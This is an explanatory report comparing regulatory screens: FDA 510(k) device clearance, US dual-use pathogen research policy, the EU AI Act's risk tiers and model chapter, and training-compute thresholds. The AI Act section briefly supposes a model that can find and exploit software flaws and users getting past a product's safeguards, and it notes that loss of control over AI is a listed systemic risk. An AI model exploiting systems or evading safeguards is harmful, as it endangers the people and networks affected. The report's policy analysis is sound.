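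Ardaugh and colleagues argue that a clinical trial might have caught the problem, since the Australian registry showed a high revision rate after only nine months. A trial with about 110 patients in each group would have had a good chance of distinguishing a 13% revision rate from a 3% one, but only after five years. A shorter trial would have needed more patients, because fewer hips fail early. The registries could detect the fault without a trial, but only after surgeons had implanted the device in large numbers of people.

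DePuy also made a resurfacing version of the ASR, which capped the top of the thigh bone instead of replacing it. The FDA considered resurfacing a new technique with no suitable predicate, so the device needed premarket approval. In August 2009 the agency told DePuy that its evidence of safety and effectiveness was inadequate, and the company never sold the device in the United States. The ASR XL, which had the same metal-on-metal joint, was already on sale there. Premarket approval did keep a similar device off the US market, although by 2009 the FDA's reviewers could also draw on registry results that had not existed in 2005.

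### Speed, cost and recall rates

The best argument for the 510(k) route is that full review of every device would be very expensive. GAO reports that in 2005 the FDA spent an average of about $18,200 to review a 510(k) application and $870,000 to review a premarket approval application. In 2009 the standard fees for companies were $3,693 and $200,725, respectively. The FDA aimed to decide 90% of 510(k) applications within 90 days, but only 60% of premarket approval applications within 180 days.

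At those prices, full review of the 13,199 class I and II applications that the FDA handled in fiscal years 2003 to 2007 would have cost about $11.5 billion, compared with about $240 million under 510(k). Cost hardly justifies the exception for class III, because full review of all 342 class III applications that went through 510(k) would have added about $290 million over five years, or less than $60 million a year.

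Defenders also point out that most cleared devices cause no serious trouble. There is no good figure for the share that do, but two rough estimates are possible. MedDeviceGuide's *FDA 510(k) Predicate Best Practices* cites a 2023 study in the medical journal *JAMA*, led by Kadakia, of 127 devices that had class I recalls, the most serious kind, between 2017 and 2021. The FDA cleared more than 12,000 applications in the five years that GAO studied, so if it cleared them at a similar pace later, the rate was about 1%. Cardiovascular Business' *GAO says FDA needs stricter policies for some device approvals, recalls* reports a much broader count of 3,510 voluntary recalls between 2005 and 2009, or about 7 for every 100 devices on the FDA's list. This count includes recalls for minor faults and recalls of devices that did not use the 510(k) route.

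The lower figure includes only class I recalls, so it would miss a failure like that of the ASR XL, whose 2010 recall the FDA put in class II. Recall rates also count each product once, however many patients received it. The Institute of Medicine did not believe that unsafe devices had caused a public-health crisis, but it found that the available data on devices after sale were too poor to judge their safety. It was somewhat reassured that doctors had continued to use older class II devices for decades. That reasoning does not apply to metal-on-metal hips, because surgeons had stopped using the older designs they descended from.

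The Kadakia study found that 44% of the 127 recalled devices had a predicate with a class I recall. Devices with such a predicate were 6.4 times as likely to have a class I recall. Some of this difference may reflect the type of device, since a new heart pump will usually have an older heart pump as its predicate, and all heart pumps are risky. Even so, a predicate's recall history is easy to check and appears to be a useful warning.

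*Stifling Medical Device Innovation*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group, argues that most criticism of 510(k) misunderstands how the route works and why Congress designed it that way. This is partly right, since Congress never meant class III devices to use it permanently. But the sorting into classes is imperfect too. GAO found that a quarter of the class II applications the FDA cleared were for devices that were implantable, were life-sustaining or posed a significant risk to patients. In UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), Rita Redberg, who co-wrote the ancestry article, called for randomised trials of high-risk devices and noted that even premarket approval does not always require them.

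### What the FDA has changed

In May 2011 the FDA ordered all five companies selling metal-on-metal total hips in the United States to study how patients were faring. In January 2013 it proposed requiring premarket approval for these hips, and it issued the final order in February 2016. Companies had until 18 May 2016 to apply or stop selling. The FDA now lists no approved metal-on-metal total hip on the US market, though it has approved two resurfacing devices. It has also helped develop laboratory tests that put implants under more extreme loads.

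According to GAO, the agency closed the wider class III exception in December 2019, 43 years after Congress created it. Every type of device that had benefited from the exception now either needs premarket approval or belongs to a lower class.

The 510(k) route has changed much less. The Institute of Medicine had recommended replacing it, but it remains the main route to market for class II devices. In September 2023 the FDA published three draft guidance documents, on predicates, clinical data and implants, according to Citeline's *FDA Issues Three Draft Guidance Documents*. RAPS notes that in the draft on predicates, the FDA advises companies to choose devices that have met or exceeded expectations for safety and performance, and to consider their recall history. In early 2026 the FDA still listed the guidance on predicates and clinical data as "Under Construction". Even the final versions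 will be recommendations, so a company will be able to cite a weaker predicate if the law allows it.

Other recent changes concern the agency's workload. In June 2026 the FDA said it would stop expecting 510(k) applications for certain low-risk devices that it had never classified, according to 24x7. RAPS's *MDUFA VI deal promises to boost domestic priorities, review consistency* reports that the agency's next user-fee agreement with industry is meant to make reviews more consistent rather than faster. In October 2026 the device centre was still rebuilding its staff after job cuts in 2025, according to RAPS's *Tarver*.

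## Oversight of dangerous pathogen research by list and by expected result

When FDA reviewers compare a new medical device with an older one, they first check that the two have the same intended use. In research on dangerous pathogens, intended use is a poor guide to danger. In 2012 two research teams reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a stand-in for people. The results suggested how the virus might evolve this ability in nature. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that some experts think such work helps in developing vaccines, while others fear that someone could use the published results to make a weapon. Accidents are also a danger, because a virus that escapes a laboratory spreads the same way whatever its makers intended.

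Officials call this dual-use research. Screening by declared purpose would pass nearly all of it, since most of the researchers do want to prevent disease. Purpose still matters when officials decide whether a project's benefits justify its risks, but they need another way to choose which projects to examine. The US government has tried choosing them by a list of dangerous agents and, more recently, by each experiment's likely result.

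### Fifteen agents and seven effects

The government's 2012 policy on "dual use research of concern" covered projects that used one of 15 listed agents and toxins and could be expected to have one of seven listed effects, such as making the agent more harmful, easier to spread or harder to treat. Reviewers then judged whether someone could "directly" misapply the results to pose a significant threat. A companion policy in 2014 made research institutions responsible for assessing such projects and planning how to reduce the risks.

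The list made the first step easy, because a laboratory knows whether it works with the Ebola virus. But a project had to meet every condition to be flagged, as with the ten criteria for American mines. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB, 2023), a panel of outside experts, concluded that the policies had worked as intended but covered only a small fraction of life-science research. It called the list-based approach "inherently less adaptive" than the alternatives.

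All 15 agents were also on the Federal Select Agent Program's longer list, which has the force of law. Laboratories that hold these agents must register and accept inspections, and their researchers must pass background checks. The COVID-19 pandemic showed how hard it is to keep such a list up to date. According to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023), the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had not added the virus that causes COVID-19 because laboratories would have had to report every positive patient sample, and the law allowed exemptions for at most 60 days. This was a good reason, but it meant that the list omitted a well-known pandemic virus.

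In April 2021 an official at a research institution voluntarily told the Federal Select Agent Program about planned work that could make SARS-CoV-2 more dangerous. Seven months later the CDC added certain hybrids of that virus and the 2003 SARS virus to its list of regulated agents. The entry was narrow enough not to disrupt testing, but it did not cover a hybrid that researchers at Boston University described in 2022.

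### The 2017 framework

The ferret studies and a series of safety lapses at federal laboratories led the government in 2014 to pause funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more transmissible or more harmful. In 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) introduced a framework for such research that had no list of agents. The department's funding agencies had to refer any proposal "reasonably anticipated to create, transfer, or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" to a departmental review group. A potential pandemic pathogen was one likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent, meaning likely to cause serious illness or death. It was "enhanced" if someone had increased its transmissibility or virulence.

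The group weighed risks against benefits and considered whether a safer method could answer the same question. Its recommendations were not binding.

The framework excluded naturally occurring pathogens, surveillance (such as collecting and sequencing samples) and activities associated with developing or producing vaccines. Because of the exclusions for surveillance and vaccines, screening again depended partly on the purpose of the work.

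A framework without a list could in principle cover a newly discovered virus, but it did not always do so. National Institutes of Health (NIH) officials told GAO that a grant to study bat coronaviruses related to SARS fell outside the framework because nobody had shown that the newly found viruses infected humans, and because the officials did not expect the experiments to make them more virulent or transmissible in people. The first reason treats a lack of evidence as a sign of safety, which is a poor rule for viruses that are new to science. After the second year's progress report, NIH identified a risk in hybrid viruses that the researchers had already made. It then added a condition that work stop if such viruses grew much faster.

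### An undefined phrase and four referrals

In 2023, GAO mainly criticized HHS for setting no standard for "reasonably anticipated". One expert told GAO that some people might take the phrase to mean more likely than not, and others to mean certain. Suppose 100 experiments each have a 5% chance of producing a pathogen that could cause a pandemic. On either reading, nobody would refer any of them, although on average five would produce such a pathogen.

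HHS and CDC officials agreed that a clearer definition would help. NIH officials thought the criteria were already well defined, but the NIH institute that funds most of this research had written its own guidance, which told staff to refer a project if they were in doubt.

By September 2022 the review group had considered only three projects, all on influenza, and two of those were projects from 2013 that the funding pause had interrupted. By July 2025 the total was four. Researchers changed three of the four to make them acceptable, and the other did not receive funding. Over most of this period NIH supported 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving the 15 listed agents.

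The low number does not prove that the screen missed anything. Most work with a dangerous agent does not make it more dangerous. NSABB had advised in 2016 that only a small subset of "gain-of-function" research, which gives an organism new or stronger traits, needed extra review. Researchers could also remove the part of a proposal that required referral, so the framework may have prevented some risky work without a formal review.

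But the group could examine only what funding agencies sent it, and there was no equivalent of the universal hospital inspections that exposed the faults in CQC's risk score. There is also no agreed disaster to work backwards from. Of the eight experts GAO interviewed for its 2026 report, seven did not identify any outbreak that had definitely resulted from this kind of research. The eighth believed that COVID-19 had, "beyond a reasonable doubt".

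Outsiders could not easily check the group's work either. HHS did not disclose who was in the group, partly because staff had received threats, and GAO could not tell whether the members had the right expertise. By December 2025, HHS had still not acted on GAO's recommendations to define the phrase and publish more about the reviews.

### The proposal to widen the scope

In January 2023 NSABB voted unanimously to recommend federal review of work likely to produce a pathogen that was at least moderately transmissible or at least moderately virulent, if it would also pose a severe threat to public health or national security. The old definition was narrower and required a pathogen to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent. Requiring both is a poor way to judge how many people a pathogen could kill. The 2003 SARS virus killed about 10% of the people it infected, but it infected only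 about 8,000 and killed fewer than 800. A virus that killed one in a thousand but infected 100 million would kill 100,000.

The board also proposed to end the blanket exclusions for surveillance and vaccine work, with a faster review for urgent projects. The seven effects would trigger a review for any human, animal or plant pathogen, not just the 15 listed agents. The board wanted to remove the words "directly misapplied" because they could exclude serious threats, whether deliberate or accidental. It also wanted the same oversight for privately funded research, most of which was outside the existing rules. White House officials could not tell GAO how much research of this kind was privately funded.

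Several researchers objected at the meeting. Seema Lakdawala, a microbiologist at Emory University, said that it is difficult to predict how a virus will spread among people, and that extra reviews would delay the monitoring of H5N1. Jeremy Kamil of Louisiana State University warned that delays could impede new antiviral drugs, and said that the largest new viral threats come from nature. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thought the proposed scope was too broad and the standard too subjective. She expected the proposal to slow or stop necessary work.

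The worry about surveillance is persuasive, because a review that takes months is useless during an outbreak. Mark Denison, a board member, noted that the draft had no mechanism for rapidly excluding harmless work. The difficulty of predicting results is a weaker reason to keep the narrow definition, because it also makes it harder to be confident that an experiment is safe. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, supported the changes, including the emphasis on what the work would produce.

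A broader screen could also work badly if the people running it are overworked. The research consortium EBRC (2023) warned that overloaded institutions might abandon whole areas of research or set their thresholds for review too high. Higher thresholds would increase false negatives, which the board wanted to reduce. US mine inspectors had done something similar when they limited the number of warning letters per office.

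### The 2024 policy and the 2025 order

The White House science office issued a new policy in May 2024 that adopted much of this advice. According to a presentation from COGR, an association of research universities, the dual-use category would expand from the old list to all pathogens in Risk Groups 3 and 4, which cause the most serious human disease. Research in a second category, for pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential, would need review by a departmental committee.

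In October 2024, 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers discussed the policy at a two-day workshop. *Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) reports that participants supported the policy's goals but found its wording so ambiguous that two institutions could apply the same rule quite differently. They also complained that they would get no money for the extra work. The organisers had invited the participants, and the policy was not yet in force, so this is evidence of how confusing the text was rather than how well the policy would have worked.

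The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. In an executive order the day before, President Trump gave the science office 120 days to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. He also told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. On 18 June, NIH gave institutions until 30 June to check all their projects and report any that met the definition (Elliott 2025). The replacement policy, due in September 2025, did not appear until July 2026.

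### The 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes itself as a shift from a "list-based approach to a risk-based approach". It keeps seven outcomes very similar to those of 2012 but applies them to any biological agent.

| Policy | Agents covered | What triggers closer review |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 15 listed agents and toxins | One of seven effects, with a threat from direct misuse |
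| 2017 | Any potential pandemic pathogen | Likely creation, transfer or use of an enhanced version |
| 2024 | Risk Groups 3 and 4, and potential pandemic pathogens | Possible misuse, or enhanced pandemic potential |
| 2026 | Any biological agent | One of seven outcomes, with possible serious harm to society |

The government will no longer fund research that seeks one of the seven outcomes, or has a "substantial risk" of producing one, if serious harm to society could follow. A new independent body must review research that merely could produce such an outcome, and should finish within 90 days where practicable. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, but the science office will monitor developments where biology and artificial intelligence meet.

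This partly answers GAO's criticism. The policy counts an outcome as possible if relevant experts would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which would probably cover the experiments with a 5% chance. But the policy does not define "substantial risk", the phrase that separates banned research from research that needs a review. Researchers must also weigh any contribution to medical treatments against the possible harm, so purpose still affects the decision.

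Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk banning research that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter rules, thinks the policy could prove too lax or too strict, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). The same Chinese news report says that about half of the 40 projects suspended since 2025 concern tuberculosis. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

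The suspensions suggest that a broad definition can produce many false positives, although institutions had only 12 days to check their projects. The harm done by a false positive is also in dispute. Four of GAO's eight experts thought gain-of-function research of concern had helped to produce vaccines and treatments, and four disagreed. That dispute matters little for the tuberculosis projects if, as critics believe, they were never especially dangerous.

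The suspensions will continue until agencies have issued guidance, which was due in mid-November 2026, and the new review system is in place. The ban does not cover privately funded research, but institutions that receive federal money must report any such work that could be dangerous.

### Researchers as the first judges

A list is clear, and an outsider can check whether a laboratory has followed it. But it cannot include an organism that does not exist yet, such as "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of natural molecules. The 2026 policy covers mirror organisms because of the harm they might do. This approach covers more research, but somebody must forecast the result of each experiment, and the person who knows most about it is usually the scientist who wants to do it.

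Under the 2026 policy, the lead researcher must state in writing whether a proposal could have one of the seven outcomes. The institution and the funding agency then check the answer. Members of NSABB had favoured starting with researchers because they understand their own work best and could speed up the process. Alex John London, a philosopher on the board, was uneasy about leaving so much to institutions because an outbreak would not stay local. The FAA faced a similar problem with the 737 MAX, when it relied on Boeing to point out what was new.

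Researchers have a reason to under-report possible dangers, because reporting one can lead to months of delay or a refusal. They also have a reason to over-report, because they can lose federal funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise a danger. The threat of punishment may make them more careful, but it may also lead them to avoid useful research that comes close to the definition. Researchers can also make honest mistakes in their forecasts, so they must stop work and notify officials within 24 hours if an experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition of banned research.

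The independent body may also audit a random sample of up to 25% of the proposals that researchers have declared harmless. If researchers made 10,000 such declarations in a year and 20 were wrong, auditing the full 25% would cover 2,500 declarations and catch about five of the errors, provided the auditors recognised them. It would also let the government estimate how many dangerous projects the screen was missing. But the policy sets no minimum number of audits, and 2,500 a year would be far more than the four projects that reached the old review group in about eight years.

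## The EU AI Act: from screening uses to screening models

In 2026 the US government stopped using a list of dangerous agents to choose which pathogen research to examine closely. The European Union's AI Act also began with a list, in this case of AI uses, but legislators kept it and added a second screen for general-purpose models. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the law in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024.

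### Four tiers of use

Carey (2025) explains in *Regulating Uncertainty* that the proposal built on the EU's existing product safety system. The proposal sorted AI systems into four tiers. The top tier would ban a few practices, such as social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). Companies selling high-risk systems would have to manage the risks, keep technical documentation and provide for human oversight. For chatbots and some other systems, the only duty would be to make clear that they were AI. The lowest tier, for everything else, would carry no new duties.

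A system can enter the high-risk tier in two ways. It can be a product that already needs an independent safety check under EU law, or a safety component of one. Or it can have a use listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and law enforcement. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts CVs, scores exams or decides who can get a loan.

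The tier therefore depends mainly on the system's "intended purpose". According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this is the use that the provider, usually the company that developed the system, describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. Misuse falls outside the intended purpose by definition, even when the provider could have foreseen it.

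A company selling CV-sorting software can hardly hide its purpose, because its customers need to know what the software does. The list of uses in Annex III has a weaker basis. Martin Ebers, a law professor at the University of Tartu, found no official document explaining how legislators chose the areas it covers. The Commission itself had acknowledged that good evidence of harm from AI was scarce. *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024) concludes that the categories were a political compromise and largely arbitrary. The technology industry group CCIA Europe supported his research.

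The list can be both too broad and too narrow. Ebers points out that it could cover a tool that only finds duplicate records, while a robot that chats with elderly people in care may fall outside it because it is not a medical device. The Commission has to review the list every year and can add uses, but Ebers doubts that the Commission can keep up with the technology.

### One model in three products

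Suppose a developer trains a language model that can do many things, including find and exploit flaws in software. Three companies build products on it.

| Product | Tier | Main duties under that tier |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe helper | Transparency | Tell users that they are dealing with AI |
| Tool that ranks job applicants | High risk | Risk management, documentation, human oversight |
| Coding agent, which writes and runs programs | Transparency or minimal | At most, tell users that they are dealing with AI |

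The tiers single out the hiring tool, which makes sense if the concern is unfair treatment of applicants. But an examination focused on hiring would probably not reveal that the model can break into computers. Nobody would look for that ability in the recipe helper either, although a user who got past its safeguards might be able to use it. The coding agent is the most worrying of the three because it can run the programs it writes, yet ordinary programming is not on the list.

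The model itself has no tier. Before anyone builds a product on it, its only purpose is to be useful for many things, and the developer cannot foresee them all.

Adding "finding software flaws" to Annex III would not help much. It would flag companies that openly sell security tools, most of which help customers repair their systems. An attacker would not declare a purpose and could use the recipe helper or the coding agent instead.

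### Exemptions and changes of purpose

Legislators adjusted the tiers, mostly to make them fit particular uses better. In 2022 the national governments proposed excluding systems that play only an accessory part in a decision, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Council of the EU Proposes Amendments to Draft AI Act* (2022). This idea became Article 6(3), which exempts a system with a listed use if it does not pose a significant risk, for example because it might only perform a narrow procedural task or improve the wording of something a person has already written. A tool that removes duplicate job applications could qualify, but one that ranks the applicants could not, because the exemption never covers systems that build profiles of people.

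Article 6(3) should reduce false positives. However, the provider decides whether its own system qualifies and must document its reasons. National authorities can check the decision only if they notice the system.

Article 25 deals with systems whose purpose changes after sale. If a recruitment agency adapts a letter-drafting office assistant to rank applicants, the assistant becomes a high-risk system. The agency then counts as its provider and takes on all of a provider's duties, and the original company is no longer the provider of that particular system.

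Under amendments made in July 2026, which appear in the European Commission's *Article 25*, the original company must normally supply technical documentation, explain known limitations and ways the system can fail, and give the agency access for testing. These duties don't apply if the company has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

Although it would be harsh to make a company support a use it had forbidden, the exception gives every company a reason to forbid high-risk uses, since doing so is easy and removes an obligation. The agency is then responsible for a system it did not build and may be unable to examine properly. It has some help, because developers of general-purpose models must give some documentation to companies that build on them. A separate part of Article 25 requires the agency and its model supplier to agree in writing on information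 and access, though a supplier that forbids high-risk uses is unlikely to sign such an agreement. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reports that guidelines on how to divide these responsibilities are being prepared.

### When the terms of service forbid high-risk uses

Banning high-risk uses in the terms of service does not always keep a general-purpose product out of the high-risk tier. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, a product would be high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude the listed high-risk uses, especially where those uses are feasible and foreseeable. A ban in the terms is not enough if the provider's advertising or examples promote the banned uses.

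This would close the easiest loophole, but the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The test also still depends on what the company writes. Two companies could sell the same model as an office assistant. One might exclude hiring in all its materials, while the other recommends the assistant "for every department". Only the second would be selling a high-risk system, though an employer could rank applicants equally well with either. An employer that used the first assistant this way would probably become its provider under Article 25, perhaps without realising it.

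Even on a strict reading, only the listed uses count as high-risk. They do not include attacking a computer network or designing a pathogen, so a company would not have to exclude either one to stay out of the high-risk tier.

One recent ban differs in considering what an AI system can do and how good its safeguards are. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems intended for this purpose. It also covers systems that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material if the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). A company therefore cannot escape the ban by declaring another purpose. This approach is easier to apply here than to hacking, where the same output may help either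 an attacker or a defender.

The same 2026 regulation took the opposite approach to safety components, clarifying that whether a component has a safety function depends on the purpose its provider has determined. Features meant only for convenience or better performance do not count.

### How models got their own chapter

The Commission's original proposal did not include general-purpose AI. In November 2021 the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate laws, circulated a draft that did. Under that draft, selling a general-purpose system would not in itself bring the system under the law. Whoever gave it a regulated purpose would be responsible for complying. This kept the law's use-based tiers unchanged by leaving the original developer out of them.

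A year later the governments adopted a stricter position, which would have applied some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, according to SCL's *Council of the EU adopts position on Artificial Intelligence Act*. A later legal act would have specified how, after a consultation and a study of the likely effects. They probably postponed the details because the maker of a general-purpose model would have to guess which of its many uses to test, while the maker of a hiring tool can simply test whether it treats men and women alike.

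The Council of the EU adopted its *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Carey describes how the arrival of such chatbots nearly derailed the Act and turned the negotiations towards "foundation models", large models that developers can adapt to many tasks. In June 2023 the European Parliament adopted a text that gave developers of these models specific duties, regardless of how the models were eventually used. That December, negotiators for the Parliament and the governments agreed on a separate chapter for general-purpose AI models.

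The chapter requires all providers of general-purpose models to document them, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft and attack.

The Act uses "systemic risk" to mean large-scale harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society from the most capable models, which differs from the term's meaning in finance. A model counts as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but the provider can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It may consider the model's size,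 its training data and how autonomously it can act.

If the model in the example counts as one with systemic risk, its developer has to look for hacking ability before anyone builds a product on it. Otherwise, the developer has only the paperwork duties, and the three products stay in their tiers.

### Objections to the model chapter

Ebers argues that this chapter contradicts the risk-based approach of the rest of the Act. He thinks risk-based rules should apply to uses of a technology, not the technology itself. A general-purpose model has so many uses that nobody can say precisely which of its risks are systemic. He adds that the Act's definition concerns effects on the market or society as a whole and leaves out the probability of harm, which is half of the usual definition of risk. The employers' federation BusinessEurope objected on similar grounds before the law was final, saying that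 broad rules for general-purpose AI were inconsistent with the logic of the Act.

The first part of this argument depends on what counts as risk-based. If the danger comes from an ability present in every product built on the model, the use is a poor proxy for the risk. The point about probability is stronger, but it applies widely. The British bank regulator decided to watch every large bank closely after its estimate for Northern Rock proved badly wrong. Regulators can defensibly examine the most capable models without first estimating how likely each is to cause a disaster, because those estimates could also be badly wrong.

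Carey, a legal scholar at Stockholm University, makes nearly the opposite complaint. He does not object to regulating models, but thinks "systemic risk" is too uncertain to tell anyone in advance what the law requires. Because a model either has systemic risk or does not, he argues, the proportionality of the four tiers is lost, and in practice the providers decide what the risks are. He also argues that although the Act covers systemic risk in models, a product through which the harm occurs may escape close oversight unless its use is on the list.

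The coding agent fits this description. Its maker might give the model access to a customer's servers, which makes an attack much easier, and still have no high-risk duties. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, argue that AI agents, which act with little supervision across changing tasks, fit neither the high-risk tier nor the model chapter well. Much of the risk depends on how a company deploys them. They also found that the Act does not require the developer of a model without systemic risk to monitor it after release or report serious incidents. This gap is real, even though the project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft, which both sell such models and agents.

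These criticisms conflict less than they seem to. Ebers is right that a model's danger depends partly on how people use it, and the blind spot Carey describes arises because the law handles models and uses in separate parts. Neither criticism shows that the use tiers alone would have caught the hacking ability.

### The Code of Practice

In July 2025, the Commission reduced some of the vagueness by publishing a voluntary code for model developers. Signing it gives a company an accepted way to show that it complies with the Act, but does not prove compliance. Signatories must consider four specified systemic risks and look for others. The four are loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Signatories must also estimate how likely and how severe each risk is, which partly answers Ebers's objection from the year before.

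Under the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a developer assesses a model before releasing it by identifying its risks, writing scenarios for how harm could happen, testing the model and deciding whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. Developers also run quicker tests at set points, for instance when training reaches a certain amount of compute or more users get access, and the results can trigger a full assessment. These quick tests are a form of triage that developers carry out on their own models.

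The developer also chooses the criteria for what is acceptable, though it has to justify them and show them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. Carey's worry about leaving decisions to companies therefore still applies. But the Code does something about his blind spot, because it asks developers to consider, as far as they can foresee it, the software into which others may build a model and the computing power available when it runs. The assessment of the model therefore includes the context of use again, but as the developer imagines it.

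### Models "similarly safe" to earlier ones

The Code eases duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than another one. A developer must normally have outside experts test a model with systemic risk. It can skip this if it shows that the model is similarly safe to one already shown to comply with the Code, according to the article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* on Kris Yotam's wiki. The comparison depends partly on the two models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. The developer of a similarly safe model also doesn't have to publish summaries of its safety assessment, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Any signatory can reuse the parts of an earlier assessment that are still appropriate.

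The talk *The EU Code of Practice* explained the rule with Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, a family of models from the American developer Anthropic. If the company shows that Opus, the largest, is safe and protects the other two in a similar way, it has very little extra to do for them. This is sensible because a smaller model in the same family can usually do less, and testing all three in full would take experts away from the one most likely to be dangerous.

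The rule resembles the 510(k) route for medical devices, but it has a better starting point because someone must have assessed the earlier model. The main uncertainty is how large a difference the comparison allows. A benchmark may not test the ability that matters, and two models with equal scores may differ in how easily users can get past their safeguards. To prevent the drift seen in hip implants, developers would have to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders had fully tested, not with the one just before it.

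Under a second exception, a developer may go without outside testing if it cannot find a qualified evaluator. This is understandable while few organisations can do the work, but the exception is unrelated to how safe the model is.

### The high-risk rules slip to 2027 and 2028

By late 2026 the Commission could enforce the rules for models, which legislators had added last, but the rules for the high-risk tier at the centre of the original proposal had not yet taken effect.

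| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | No change |
| Duties for general-purpose models | August 2025 | No change |
| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | No change |
| High-risk uses in Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The amendment that postponed the high-risk rules came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of them would have applied. Legislators gave two main reasons. The technical standards that tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national bodies that would check compliance. CERRE reports that the Commission had wanted to tie the new dates to the arrival of the standards, but legislators preferred fixed dates. Fixed dates let companies plan, but they do not ensure that the standards will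 be ready.

The national authorities were behind schedule. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that by March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which office would be their single point of contact. Postponing the rules also increases the number of products that may never have to follow them. A system already on the market when the rules start to apply generally has to comply only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2030.

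### Enforcing the model rules

On 2 August 2026 the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, test models and order changes. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). It also opened channels for complaints, for whistle-blowers, and for companies that build on a model and suspect its developer of breaking the rules. These channels could help it find problems that developers have not reported, which the FAA had no good way of doing with Boeing.

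The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions. In an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, said that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevent people or AI from stealing their models. The Commission also asked how much access developers give outside evaluators and how they monitor models after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright.

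Virkkunen said the Commission did not send requests to some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. This is a reasonable way to save time if those contacts covered the same questions. But a developer's willingness to talk to the regulator is weak evidence of how dangerous its models are. The FSA made the mistake of treating cooperation as a sign of low risk when it gave a "regulatory dividend" to banks that cooperated with it.

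The Commission has to be selective because it has few people. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the unit responsible for evaluating models at 36 staff. If each works about 1,600 hours a year, the unit has about 57,600 hours. That would cover about seven developers a year if each took as many hours as American examiners spent on Silicon Valley Bank in 2019.

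The comparison is rough, since developers do most of the testing themselves and a panel of 60 independent scientists supports the office. But checking a developer's tests takes time and skill, especially if new models arrive every few weeks. In a report cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the organisation Pour Demain judged the office's planned staffing inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

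## Training compute as a screen for dangerous models

The AI Office has too few people to examine every general-purpose model, so it needs a quick way to decide which to examine first. The AI Act's main criterion is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. This is a size threshold, like the asset thresholds that sorted American banks, and it can flag a model before anyone has tested what the model can do.

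### Counting the operations

A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers that the developer's computers adjust during training. The training text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the computers first make a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). They then work out how to adjust the parameters to improve the prediction, which takes about four more. The total is therefore roughly:

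training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

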